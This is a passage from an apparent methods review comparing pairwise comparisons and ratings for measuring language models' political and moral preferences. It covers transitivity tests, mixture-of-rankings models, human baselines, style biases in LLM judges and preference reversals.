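Researchers can test whether a forced choice reflects a weak preference or the question format by asking about the same pairs with and without a neutral option. If the model calls two policies equal when it can, but picks the same one in both orders and under several wordings when forced to choose, it has a weak preference. If its forced choices change with the order or the wording, the format created the apparent preference.

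Reporting refusals also helps with forced choices, because readers can then distinguish a model that splits its votes evenly from one that seldom votes. *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections* (2025) asked models to vote for either a left-wing or a right-wing candidate. It repeated each experiment 100 times, switched the candidates' order in half the runs, and reported the number of refusals along with the votes.

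### Circular triads

Even if every choice reflects a preference, the choices may not fit into one ranking. Suppose a model chooses a carbon tax over new railways, new railways over cheaper childcare, and cheaper childcare over a carbon tax. Whichever policy the researcher ranks first, the model has chosen another over it. This loop is called a circular triad, and it violates transitivity.

Bradley–Terry scores do not distinguish circular preferences from indifference. If a language model chooses policy A over B, B over C, and C over A, each policy wins one comparison and loses one, so all three get the same score. Researchers therefore have to look for circular triads in the original choices.

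Comparing three options in pairs can produce eight results, two of which are circular, so a model that answers at random produces circular triads 25% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues measured this rate in 23 models, using 500 possible events and outcomes. The rate fell sharply as models became more capable, to below 1% for the largest. A single set of utilities also predicted the larger models' choices more accurately. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found the same link between capability and coherence with new sets of items, including real-world tasks.

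The 1% figure depends on the items, though. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and even a fairly noisy judge will seldom produce a loop among three outcomes that far apart. Fifty moderate proposals on housing policy would be a harder test, because many would be close together.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, used a standard measure from 1940, the coefficient of consistency:

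ζ = 1 − *T* / *T*max

*T* is the number of circular triads, and *T*max is the largest number possible, which is *n*(*n*² − 1)/24 for an odd number of items *n* and *n*(*n*² − 4)/24 for an even number. If every pair has been compared once, the researcher can calculate *T* from each item's number of wins, *s*:

*T* = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 − Σ *s*(*s* − 1)/2

Suppose five policies win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons. They form ten triples. A policy with w wins beats both other policies in w(w − 1)/2 triples, which gives 6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 8, so the remaining two triples are circular. The maximum for five items is 5, so ζ = 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. With many items, ζ is close to 1 minus four times the share of circular triples, so random answers give about 0 and perfectly transitive answers give 1.

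Pokharel and colleagues had three small open models compare homeless households by vulnerability and emergency patients by urgency. They measured how consistent the choices were within a run and how closely the final rankings from two runs agreed. A model can do well on only one of these measures. If it makes the same circular choices every time, its rankings are stable but its choices are inconsistent. It can also choose consistently within each run but follow a new random ranking each time, which makes its rankings unstable.

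On 698 families, Llama 3 8B had a consistency coefficient of 0.87 and Qwen2.5 7B had 0.79, which means about 3% of Llama's triples and 5% of Qwen's were circular. But Qwen's rankings were more stable, with a Kendall's τ of 0.93 between runs, compared with 0.88 for Llama. Getting the same political ranking twice is therefore not enough to show that a model's preferences are consistent. The difference in stability did not appear in emergency triage, where all three models' stability scores were within 0.003 of one another.

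Position effects can produce circular triads too. If a model has only weak preferences among three policies and tends to answer "A", the order of each pair will determine the winner. Pokharel and colleagues put each pair in a random order in their complete tests on 30 items, so some of the circular triads may have come from the order of the options. Asking about each pair in both orders would help identify them.

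A researcher can check for circular triads without comparing every pair, because a random sample of items has, on average, the same share of circular triads as the full list. With 150 policies, the researcher could first compare a random 30, which takes 435 pairs instead of 11,175. If many triads are circular, more comparisons will not make the choices consistent.

### Strong stochastic transitivity

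Because a model's answers vary between runs, counting loops misses some violations. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. If the choices come from one ranking with the same amount of noise on every item, A should beat C at least as often as B does, which is at least 80% of the time. This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats C only 65% of the time, there is no loop, because A still usually wins, but the rate is 15 points below the required minimum.

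The Bradley–Terry model gives a more exact prediction. The gap between A and B is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, and the gap between B and C is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The gap between A and C should therefore be 2.23, so A should beat C about 90% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires only that A beat C at least 80% of the time, because it doesn't assume an exact relationship between gaps and win rates.

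*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven open models on four tasks. Each task asked the models to choose between two items: the funnier joke, the larger American city, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person a self-driving car should sacrifice. The last task came from the Moral Machine, an experiment on human moral judgement. Each task had 50 items, and the researchers asked about every pair in both orders, with four versions of the prompt and random letters as labels.

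They then simulated the violations that chance alone would produce if each model had one noisy ranking. The models' actual violations were larger in nearly every case. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete. The violations remained when the researchers analysed each prompt and order separately, so pooling could not explain them.

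The violations were clear but often modest in size. The table shows how far the win rates of two pairs of related models fell short of the condition, on average, beyond what chance would produce:

| Model | Moral Machine | City populations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.6 points | 2.4 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.3 points | 1.1 points |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.9 points | 3.0 points |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 8.6 points | 0.02 points |

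Both newer models were more consistent than their predecessors about city sizes, but Qwen 3.6 was less consistent than Qwen 2.5 on the moral dilemmas. This complicates the claim that coherence grows with capability, at least among models of this size. Part of Qwen 3.6's greater inconsistency could come from decisiveness, because a model that chooses almost at random has win rates near 50%, which leave little room for large inconsistencies.

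Failing the test also doesn't rule out every kind of single ranking. The test assumes equal noise on every item, whereas the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues use gives each item its own variance. Suppose policies A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0. A and B each have a variance of 0.5, but C is vaguely worded and has a variance of 15.5. A then beats B 84% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C only 69% of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity even though the means form a single ranking. But the Thurstonian model can't explain a loop in the underlying win rates, such as the one among the athlete, the executive and the old woman, because it always predicts that the item with the higher mean will win more than half the time.

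### Mixtures of rankings

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model may draw on several rankings, each of which is consistent. The idea comes from voting theory, where a group of consistent voters can produce a circular result. Suppose a chatbot judges three policies by cost, fairness or popularity, each a third of the time:

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Carbon tax | Railways | Childcare |
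| Fairness | Railways | Childcare | Carbon tax |
| Popularity | Childcare | Carbon tax | Railways |

The carbon tax beats the railways under two of the three criteria, the railways beat childcare under two, and childcare beats the carbon tax under two. The first policy in each of these pairs therefore wins 67% of the time, and the three results form a loop, even though every ranking the chatbot uses is consistent.

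To test this, Chawla and colleagues fitted up to five Bradley–Terry rankings to each model's choices. In their formula, the probability that *i* beats *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = Σ πₖ × [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)))]

where πₖ is how often the model uses ranking *k*, θᵢₖ is item *i*'s score in that ranking, and αₖ is how often the model simply flips a coin. They then predicted the results for pairs that they had left out of the fitting. The mixture did as well as or better than a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

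The method found recognisably different rankings in human answers to the Moral Machine. The most common, with a weight of 59%, gave priority to children and pregnant women, while another, with a weight of 26%, gave priority to doctors, executives and other high-status people. For Gemma 4 31B, the method found only one ranking, which resembled the most common human one. But Gemma's answers to these dilemmas still violated strong stochastic transitivity, so a mixture of rankings doesn't explain all of its inconsistency.

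A model whose choices fit several rankings does not necessarily have several sets of values. Four of the seven models also needed more than one ranking for city populations, a question with a single correct answer. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the 19th-largest American city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion". A model's answers about a policy could likewise be inconsistent because some of them rest on a mistake about what the policy would do.

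In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found less support for mixtures. They asked GPT-5.2, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Llama 4 which of two moral violations was worse, covering seven principles such as loyalty, fairness and sanctity. They used six sets of examples, from more to less severe, and presented each in both orders, for 60 sets of choices across the five models. They turned reasoning off and read the probability of each answer from the model's first token.

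In 60% of the sets, a single ranking matched the more likely choice in every pair. Every choice followed the ranking with a probability of at least 90% in only eight sets (13%), six of which came from GPT-5.2. A mixture of rankings fit 22% of the sets.

The mixture test set a different requirement from the test for one ranking. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. At most 10% of the rankings in the mixture can put B above A, and at most 10% can put C above B. Any ranking that puts C above A must do at least one of these, so at most 20% can, and A must beat C at least 80% of the time. A model that chose A over C 70% of the time would fail this test but pass the test for one ranking, which requires only that A win at least half the time.

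The mixtures that Chawla and colleagues fitted always meet this condition, so they could not exactly reproduce the choices in the other 78% of Wasson and colleagues' sets. The mixtures might still predict those choices better than a single Bradley–Terry ranking would. The two studies also used different models and questions, and Chawla and colleagues let reasoning models think before answering.

Wasson and colleagues also found large position effects. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second-least bad in the other. But when they averaged each model's choices over all twelve sets, four of the five models had clear and nearly identical rankings. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual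 sets.

Wasson and colleagues call the averaged ranking an artifact. But averaging over both orders is the usual way to cancel a position effect, and an average can reveal a tendency that is hard to see in any one noisy set of choices. Testing whether the averaged ranking predicts choices about new examples would show whether it is an artifact or reflects a real tendency. Until then, a ranking averaged over many prompts is weak evidence that the model's choices fit that ranking on any single prompt.

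### What this means for a political ranking

Few of these tests used political items. The tests by Pokharel, Chawla, Wasson and Mahajan and their colleagues did not cover policies or parties. The 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used to measure coherence included a few policies, such as a national carbon tax, but the reported rate of circular triads covers all the outcomes together.

The most direct evidence comes from *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, which fitted a separate ranking to each of seven models' choices between policies. The rankings predicted 92.1% of held-out choices on average, ranging from 88.9% for DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.5 9B to 95.8% for MiMo V2.5 Pro. The choices also passed the study's transitivity checks. However, choices between policies were the least predictable of the four subjects studied, while choices between religions were the most predictable,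 at 98.6%.

One ranking is therefore a good approximation of these models' policy choices. The 8% of choices it mispredicts could come from policies that are almost tied, or from real inconsistencies like those in the moral dilemmas. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations from the overall accuracy alone, but they could by repeating the mispredicted comparisons many times. Near-ties would have win rates close to 50%, while real inconsistencies would produce clear preferences that contradict the ranking.

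If a model's choices among three left-wing policies form a loop, but all three beat every right-wing policy, the model still leans left, although none of the three ranks first. If the loop includes both left-wing and right-wing policies, the measured lean could depend on which pairs the researcher asks about. The ends of a ranking may be more reliable than the middle. In the sets that fitted one ranking, Wasson and colleagues found that physical harm was among the two worst violations 78% of the time, while sanctity ranked anywhere from first to last.

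A mixture of opposing political rankings would be harder to detect. Suppose a model follows a left-wing ranking 70% of the time and its exact reverse 30% of the time. Every policy then beats every policy below it in the left-wing ranking 70% of the time, which creates no loops and satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. A model that has only the left-wing ranking but answers at random 60% of the time would produce the same win rates. But if the first model keeps to one ranking throughout a conversation, three in ten of its users would get consistently right-wing answers, while each user of the second would get a mixture. A researcher could look for this by asking for several comparisons in each conversation and checking whether the right-wing answers cluster in the same conversations.

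## Which format orders the same items better?

Circular and shifting choices would matter less if comparisons still ordered items more accurately than ratings do. High scores in separate studies aren't enough to show whether they do. Le Mens and Gallego's averaged ratings and Wu and colleagues' comparisons both ordered US senators much as their votes do, but Le Mens and Gallego gave models the senators' tweets, while Wu and colleagues gave ChatGPT only the senators' names. A fair test uses both formats on the same items and checks both orderings against the same reference.

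### The human baseline

The expectation that pairwise comparisons will order items better than ratings comes from research on people. In *A Pairwise Comparison Framework for Fast, Flexible, and Reliable Human Coding*, Carlson and Montgomery (2017) wanted to get reliable measures from non-experts whose judgements might be biased or erratic. They had online workers compare political texts in pairs and used a computer model to turn the answers into scores. They tested the method on advertisements for US Senate candidates and on State Department human rights reports.

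Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* that online workers' pairwise comparisons were more reliable than experts' direct ratings. The two methods still produced similar orderings, with correlations of 0.85 for how negative advertisements were and 0.77 for how much fear of immigration people expressed in survey answers. Those correlations don't show which method was closer to the truth, and the methods differed in who made the judgments as well as in format.

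Comparison also helps in radiology. Attia and Chudziak cite a study in which observers agreed more about the quality of CT scans when they compared them in pairs than when they rated them.

One reason is that people use rating scales differently. Suppose a strict worker rates every advertisement a point higher for negativity than a lenient one would. If each worker rates half the advertisements, the strict worker's half will look more negative than it is. Comparisons avoid this problem because the same worker judges both advertisements in a pair.

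A single language model that rates every item doesn't have this problem. If it adds a point to every rating, the order stays the same. Comparisons therefore have less to correct in a model than in a group of people, though they can still help separate items that heaping leaves tied.

### Three kinds of political text

Licht and colleagues tested whether the human advantage carries over to models. They used three sets of texts that online workers had already compared in pairs:

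| Texts | Quality judged | Number of texts | Pairs compared by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers about immigration | Fear or anxiety | 334 | 6,489 |
| Advertisements from the 2008 US Senate elections | Negativity towards candidates | 935 | 9,489 |
| Statements in congressional hearings | Grandstanding | 3,499 | 38,348 |

The first two sets came from Carlson and Montgomery. Grandstanding means sending a political message instead of seeking information. Licht and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the human comparisons in each set and used the scores as the reference.

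The researchers then tested five open models: three sizes of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. For ratings, a model scored each text from 1 to 9, and the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by probability. For comparisons, they showed each pair in four versions, swapping the order of the texts and the labels "Text 1" and "Text 2", and averaged the results. For one pair, the probability that the model chose a particular text was 99.6%, 80.3%, 65.1% and 30.1% across the four versions, which averages to 68.8%.

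Comparisons gave better measurements than plain ratings, in which the model simply states a number. But the probability-weighted ratings matched or beat the comparisons at ordering texts. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 72B, the largest model, on 100 test texts from each set, with five worked examples in the prompt:

| Quality | Rank correlation, comparisons | Rank correlation, weighted ratings |
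|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Negativity of advertisements | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Grandstanding | 0.56 | 0.66 |

The difference on fear of immigration is small enough to be chance, since each correlation has a standard error of about 0.03. The other two differences are less likely to be chance. Ratings also matched or beat comparisons on every set for the smaller Qwen models and Llama 3.1 8B. The largest gap was on grandstanding, where Llama 3.1 8B's ratings correlated with the reference at 0.61 and its comparisons at 0.36.

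The test should have favoured comparisons, because the reference came from human comparisons of the same pairs that the models saw. Comparisons may have done worse because each text appeared in too few pairs, about 20 on average for the advertisements. Licht and colleagues tested this by doubling the number of pairs for the immigration answers, which made little difference. They didn't repeat the test on grandstanding, where the gap between the two formats was widest.

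The gap between the formats also shrinks when they are used to predict which of two texts people chose. With either format, Qwen 2.5 72B predicted 77% of the human choices on immigration, 81% on advertisements and 67% on grandstanding. People's choices between similar texts are partly random, so no ordering could predict all of them, and both formats may have been close to the highest accuracy possible.

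Even if both formats ordered the items equally well, ratings would have the advantage of needing fewer prompts. Rating all 935 advertisements takes 935 prompts, while showing a model all 9,489 pairs in four versions takes 37,956, about 40 times as many. A researcher could use the difference to repeat the ratings with dozens of different prompts.

The human reference scores contain errors. Licht and colleagues picked 60 pairs of immigration answers that Qwen's ratings and the reference scores put in clearly opposite orders. Four people judged the pairs without knowing which method had produced which order. By majority vote, they agreed with Qwen's ratings on 41 pairs and with the reference on one, and the other 18 had no winner. The exact counts should be treated with some caution, because two of the four judges had co-written the study and the judges often disagreed (Krippendorff's alpha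 was 0.41). But the result suggests that the ratings were more accurate than their correlation of 0.87 implies.

The three tasks measure fear, negativity and grandstanding, not left–right ideology. Each of these qualities ranges from none to a lot, while ideology runs between two opposite ends with a disputed middle. Politicians on both sides run attack advertisements and grandstand. Judging ideology also requires weighing economic against social issues, and the three tasks involve no equivalent decision. They do use political texts and a careful human reference, so this is still the best available comparison of the two formats for judging texts.

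### When plain ratings are the only alternative

Weighted ratings need token probabilities, which closed models often don't provide. Without them, researchers who use ratings must use plain ones, which ordered items less well than pairwise comparisons did in Licht and colleagues' tests.

*Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) also found that comparison matched human orderings more often than direct scoring did, though not on every measure. It had two 2026 models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, judge 4,897 records of people's reactions to news items, either by scoring each one from 1 to 7 or by comparing them. It counted how often each format put two records in the same order as human ratings did. With direct scores, GPT-5.4 agreed with people 68% to 76% of the time, and comparison added 1.6 to 4.0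 percentage points. Gemini's agreement rose by up to 4.2 points on some measures and did not improve on others.

Comparisons did better here even though the human reference consisted of ratings, so they lacked the advantage they had in Licht and colleagues' tests, where the reference matched their format. The gain was modest, though, and the task was to predict individual readers' reactions, which may depend on different skills from placing a text on a political scale.

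Haak and Schaer measured bias in texts that people had labelled supportive, neutral, critical or discriminatory. Direct scores and scores from ranked lists had similar, moderate correlations with the labels, so neither format was clearly better. The labels are too broad to show small differences in accuracy between the formats, because two texts that differ slightly will often have the same label.

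If labelled pairs are available, a researcher can combine the formats. Licht and colleagues trained a small language model, DeBERTa, on human comparisons to score texts individually, so each new text takes one step to score, as with ratings. With 2,000 training pairs, its rank correlations were 0.89 for immigration, 0.89 for advertisements and 0.73 for grandstanding, close to or above the best results from prompting much larger models. Training the same model to predict numerical scores directly took more data.

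### Order and distance

A method can order texts correctly and still misjudge the distances between them. Suppose four advertisements have true negativity scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9:

| Advertisement | True score | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Third | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Fourth | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Method A gets the order right, so its rank correlation is 1, but it puts three advertisements close together near the top. Method B swaps the two in the middle, which lowers its rank correlation to 0.8, but its scores are much closer to the true ones. The usual measure of this closeness is the root mean squared error (RMSE), where *s* is a method's score for a text, *r* is the reference score and *n* is the number of texts:

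RMSE = √(Σ(*s* − *r*)² / *n*)

It is 0.28 for method A and 0.09 for method B. A researcher who needs all four advertisements in the right order should prefer method A, and one who wants to know whether advertisements became much more negative between two elections should prefer method B.

Licht and colleagues' results divide along these lines. For Qwen 2.5 72B, weighted ratings ordered all three sets at least as well as comparisons, but comparisons had a smaller error on two of them:

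| Quality | RMSE, comparisons | RMSE, weighted ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Negativity of advertisements | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Grandstanding | 0.19 | 0.29 |

Some of the advantage of comparisons here may come from how the reference scores were calculated. Both the reference scores and the scores from the language models' comparisons came from Bradley–Terry models, so they are likely to be spread out in a similar way. Weighted ratings have no such link to the reference. Testing both formats against a reference based on something else, such as voting records, would show how much of the advantage remains.

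Llama 3.3 70B behaved much like method A. Its ratings of the advertisements had a high rank correlation, but it assigned so much probability to its top answer that weighting by probability barely changed the scores, which stayed bunched around 0, 0.9 and 1.

Adding worked examples to the prompt can also improve the order of the items while making the distances between them less accurate. When Qwen 2.5 72B rated grandstanding, five examples raised the rank correlation from 0.60 to 0.66 but also raised the error from 0.21 to 0.29. A researcher who chose the prompt by rank correlation would therefore have measured the distances less accurately.

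Scores that put texts in the right order but space them wrongly are easier to fix than scores that put them in the wrong order. If people have scored a small sample of texts, a researcher can stretch the model's scale to match theirs without changing the order, but this can't correct the order of two swapped texts.

### Ties, refusals and the reading of answers

Coarse scales can hide the order a model would give in a direct comparison. On Attia and Chudziak's four-step scale, rankings derived from the ratings correctly identified the party with the most emphasis on an issue 52.8% of the time, against 60.0% for direct comparisons. But this test included only the 36 cases in which one party scored higher than all the others, while the researchers had 117 answers to the direct question. In many of the remaining cases, the ratings were tied or too many were missing.

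The 36 cases are also too few to show that the formats are equally accurate. A sample of that size could easily miss a true difference of ten percentage points. Attia and Chudziak suggest repeating the test with a rating scale of seven or eleven steps, and they cite work in which a finer scale recovered much of the advantage of pairwise comparison.

Refusals affected the ratings too. Claude Sonnet gave a "don't know" response for 54% of its placements, while Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. A format that allows refusals will produce fewer orderings but may avoid some guesses.

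The way researchers extract an answer from a model's text can create a false difference between formats. Attia and Chudziak checked how often the party that a model named in a direct comparison was also the one it had rated highest. When the model ended its reply with a labelled verdict, the two matched 86.2% of the time. When the researchers instead searched the prose for words such as "most" and took the nearest party name, the match rate fell to 58.0%. In 24.6% of the replies, this search recorded the same party as having both the most and the least emphasis. Much of the apparent disagreement between ratings and comparisons in the 58.0% result therefore came from the software that read the replies.

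### Arguments from *Question Time*

The study of BBC *Question Time* by Robinson and colleagues deals with left and right directly. Its abstract reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.578 for pointwise evaluation and 0.86 for pairwise validation, which looks like a clear win for comparisons. The two figures measure different things:

| | 0.578 | 0.86 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this argument political at all? | Which argument is further to the right? |
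| Agreement between | The models themselves | The best model and people |
| Items | 800 arguments on which models were confident | Pairs on which models and people were both confident |
| What counts as agreement | Giving the same label | Giving similar ranks |

The abstract describes the first figure as agreement between people and models, but the body of the paper describes it as agreement among models. Median agreement between a model and people on the same 800 arguments was 0.424. When Robinson and colleagues added 200 arguments on which the models were unsure, agreement among the models fell from 0.578 to 0.485.

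The last row of the table matters because rankings can get a much higher alpha than labels even when people find both tasks equally hard. Suppose two people rank 100 arguments identically, except that one of them swaps the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. No argument has the same rank in both lists, so an alpha that counts only exact matches would be about zero, while an alpha that measures the distance between ranks would be above 0.999.

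The figure of 0.86 also leaves out the hardest pairs, because it covers only those that Robinson and colleagues called confident, where one argument won at least 75% of the judgements. Across all pairs, agreement for individual models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the highest agreement on confident pairs, reached 0.73.

The models rated the arguments but never compared them. The researchers converted each model's ratings into wins and losses. If a model gave one argument 70 and another 40, the first counted as the winner for "more right-wing". The study therefore tests how well models' ratings reproduce people's comparisons, and it can't show whether the models would have done better by comparing the arguments directly.

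The ratings did fairly well. GPT-4.5's ratings put about 79% of pairs in the same order as the human ranking, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers sorted the ratings into bands ten points wide before comparing them, which may have lowered the models' accuracy. Two arguments rated 62 and 68 would count as tied, even if people saw a clear difference.

Averaging the ratings of all 22 models also helped, giving an alpha of 0.81 on all pairs, higher than any single model's. The gain disappeared on the confident pairs, where the averaged ratings scored 0.79 and several single models did better. This would be expected if averaging mostly removes random errors, which matter most when two arguments are close.

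Robinson and colleagues also take their results as evidence that people compare political positions better than they rate them. Workers who labelled single arguments as political or not agreed with an alpha of only 0.305. When other workers compared arguments, the rankings from "Which statement is more left-wing?" and "Which statement is more right-wing?" agreed at 0.889.

But the higher figure describes rankings that combine thousands of answers, while the lower one describes individual workers. Individual workers often disagreed in the comparisons too. Three workers answered each question about each pair, choosing one argument, the other or "equal". All three gave the same answer for 27.9% of pairs when the question was about the left, and for 22.5% when it was about the right. Based on the published breakdown, any two of them gave the same answer about 47% of the time on the left question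 and 43% on the right, compared with 33% if they had picked at random.

The pairs were deliberately hard, since about a third matched arguments with similar scores. Even so, the strong agreement came largely from adding up many weak judgements. Averaging many ratings of each argument could have produced a similar improvement, but the workers never rated how far left or right an argument was. Two tests are missing but would be simple to run. People could rate the same 100 arguments, and the models could compare the same 934 pairs.

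### Irrelevant features

Putting two items side by side makes small differences easier to notice, whether or not they matter. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* by having four open models judge other models' answers. The judges were a small and a large version each of Llama and Qwen.

Each judge first evaluated two answers. Another model then rewrote the answer the judge liked less to make it more assertive, more flattering, or longer and more complex, without changing its facts. The judge switched its preference to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases with pairwise comparisons, and in about 9% with separate scores from 1 to 7. All four judges showed the same gap, so it wasn't specific to small models.

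This result may have arisen because the scores were too coarse to flip. In another test, where the answers followed formatting instructions equally well, the judges gave them identical scores 85% to 93% of the time but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons, although the prompt allowed ties. A score that rarely changes is less affected by irrelevant features, but it also misses some relevant ones.

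Tripathi and colleagues partly answered this by deliberately writing answers that broke one, two or three of the formatting instructions, then making these answers more assertive. Separate scores still ranked the correct answer first about as often as before. Comparisons became much less accurate, particularly when the bad answer broke only one or two instructions. The scores were therefore sensitive enough to detect a broken instruction, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would detect a smaller difference, such as that between two moderately conservative speeches.

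Tripathi and colleagues took a set of chatbot answers and made those from the three lowest-ranked models more assertive without improving their content. These models rose sharply in the rankings when judges compared answers in pairs. The shifts were smaller when judges scored each answer separately.

This seems to conflict with the personality study by Okada and colleagues, in which attempts to make a good impression affected comparisons less than ratings. But Okada and colleagues matched the two statements in each pair on desirability, so neither had an advantage, while Tripathi and colleagues deliberately made the two answers differ in style. Comparisons can cancel a bias that affects both items equally, but they can magnify a bias that affects only one.

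Political items usually differ in style. When a judge model compares a blunt speech with a hedged one to decide which is more conservative, it may treat bluntness as a sign of conservatism. A researcher can check for this by rewriting one item in a different style and counting how often the verdict changes, as Tripathi and colleagues did. Their experiments measured judgements of quality, so the figures of 35% and 9% may not apply to political comparisons.

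### Choosing and valuing

Ratings and comparisons can also disagree because people, and perhaps models, value things differently when they choose than when they rate. The best-known human example comes from gambling experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in 1971. People saw a safer bet with a high chance of a moderate prize and a riskier bet with a small chance of a large prize. Many chose the safer bet but then put a higher price on the riskier one, while far fewer did the opposite.

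Psychologists call it a preference reversal when a person chooses one option over another but rates the other higher. Some researchers concluded that people have no stable preferences and construct them to suit each question. Others concluded that the preferences are stable and that either choices or ratings measure them badly. Either explanation could apply to a model that chooses policy A over policy B but rates B higher.

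O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, point to a third explanation. Stable preferences can produce this pattern if one method is noisier than the other. Suppose everyone slightly prefers the safer bet. They choose it 90% of the time, but their prices are so erratic that the safer bet gets the higher price only 55% of the time. If the errors are independent, the two kinds of conflict occur at very different rates:

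choose safer, price riskier higher: 0.90 × 0.45 = 40.5%

choose riskier, price safer higher: 0.10 × 0.55 = 5.5%

The conflicts look heavily one-sided, even though everyone prefers the same bet throughout. Under O'Donoghue and colleagues' basic assumptions, stable preferences require each person to favour the same option more than half the time with each method.

They applied this reasoning to 323 earlier experiments and to 424 from two recent papers. In 70% to 80% of the experiments, people seemed more cautious when choosing than when valuing, as the traditional account predicts. But only 20% of the 323 earlier experiments and 12% of the 424 recent ones differed significantly from what stable preferences and noise could produce.

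A stronger test gave a different result. The recent papers had recorded choices and valuations from the same people, which let O'Donoghue and colleagues estimate the noise in each. With some added assumptions about the shape of the noise, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. People were more cautious when choosing in about half of the groups and more cautious when valuing in the rest. The format therefore does seem to change what people prefer, though not in one predictable direction, and simple counts of conflicting answers are a poor way to detect the change.

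For language models, the closest test involves prices. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, a description of a customer's preferences. They asked two kinds of question about flights, flats and hotel rooms:

1. What is the most this customer would pay for the item?
2. Given two offers with listed prices, how much would the second price have to change to make the customer indifferent between them?

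If one set of values lies behind both answers, they should fit together:

price change = (value of B − price of B) − (value of A − price of A)

Suppose a model estimates that hotel A, which costs $200, is worth $260 to the customer, and that hotel B, which costs $250, is worth $290. The customer would gain $60 from A and $40 from B, so B would have to be $20 cheaper to match A. If the model also estimates that B could cost $10 more and still match A, its two answers imply opposite choices.

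Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and compared the averages, so random variation between runs can't explain most of the differences they found. Across the six models, the two methods gave significantly different amounts in 42% to 88% of 48 comparisons, but implied clearly opposite choices in only 2% to 12.5%. The researchers counted choices as opposite only if both averages differed significantly from zero, so they would have missed reversals between offers that were almost equally good.

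The pairwise answers didn't always agree with one another either. If B is worth $20 more than A, and C is worth $30 more than B, then C should be worth $50 more than A. Ford and colleagues compared such sums with each model's direct answer and found significant differences in 6% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. These differences reversed the choice in at most 4% of cases.

In these experiments, changing the question usually changed the size of a preference more than its direction. If the same were true in politics, ratings and comparisons would agree on the order of most policies but not on the distances between them. The study is only indirect evidence because the models were predicting a customer's preferences, and both questions asked for dollar amounts rather than a simple choice between A and B. Ford and colleagues also had no answers from real customers, so they couldn't tell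 which question gave the more accurate result.

### Models' own political positions

No published study appears to measure language models' own left–right positions with both formats on the same political items. In the closest tests, models played characters with assigned personalities or judged the values in other people's job applications. Studies that measure models' political positions have used one format or the other, with different items and usually different models.

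Licht and colleagues' finding in favour of weighted ratings may not apply to measuring a model's own ideology. Rating a political statement often means saying how much one agrees with it, so acquiescence can distort the answer, whereas rating how negative an advertisement is doesn't involve agreement. A model is also more likely to refuse to give its own view on abortion than to refuse to rate an advertisement about it. Pairwise comparisons avoid the agree–disagree scale, but the order and wording of the items can still affect the results.

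A researcher could directly test which format orders items better by having each model both rate and compare the 136 policies from *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. Collecting 2,720 answers in each format would keep the amount of querying equal and would be enough to rate each policy 20 times or include it in 40 comparisons.

With no correct answer to check against, the researcher would first have to measure how well each format agrees with itself. This means splitting the prompts into two halves, building an ordering from each, and correlating the two. The results also show how closely the formats could be expected to agree with each other. If *r* is the correlation between the formats, and *a* and *b* are their correlations with themselves, then the usual correction for noise is

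corrected correlation = *r* / √(*a* × *b*)

Suppose the ratings have a reliability of 0.8, the comparisons have a reliability of 0.9, and the two formats correlate with each other at 0.8. Correcting for unreliability raises that correlation to 0.8/√0.72, or 0.94, so most of the apparent disagreement is noise. If the formats correlated at only 0.5, the corrected figure would be 0.59, and they would be measuring substantially different things.

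The researcher could also set aside some of the comparisons and predict them, once from the ratings and once from scores fitted to the remaining comparisons. If the ratings predicted them just as well, comparing policies would add little to the ordering. If the ratings did worse, the mispredicted pairs would show where the formats differ, for example on policies the model had rated the same.

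## How far do results move with wording, language and task?

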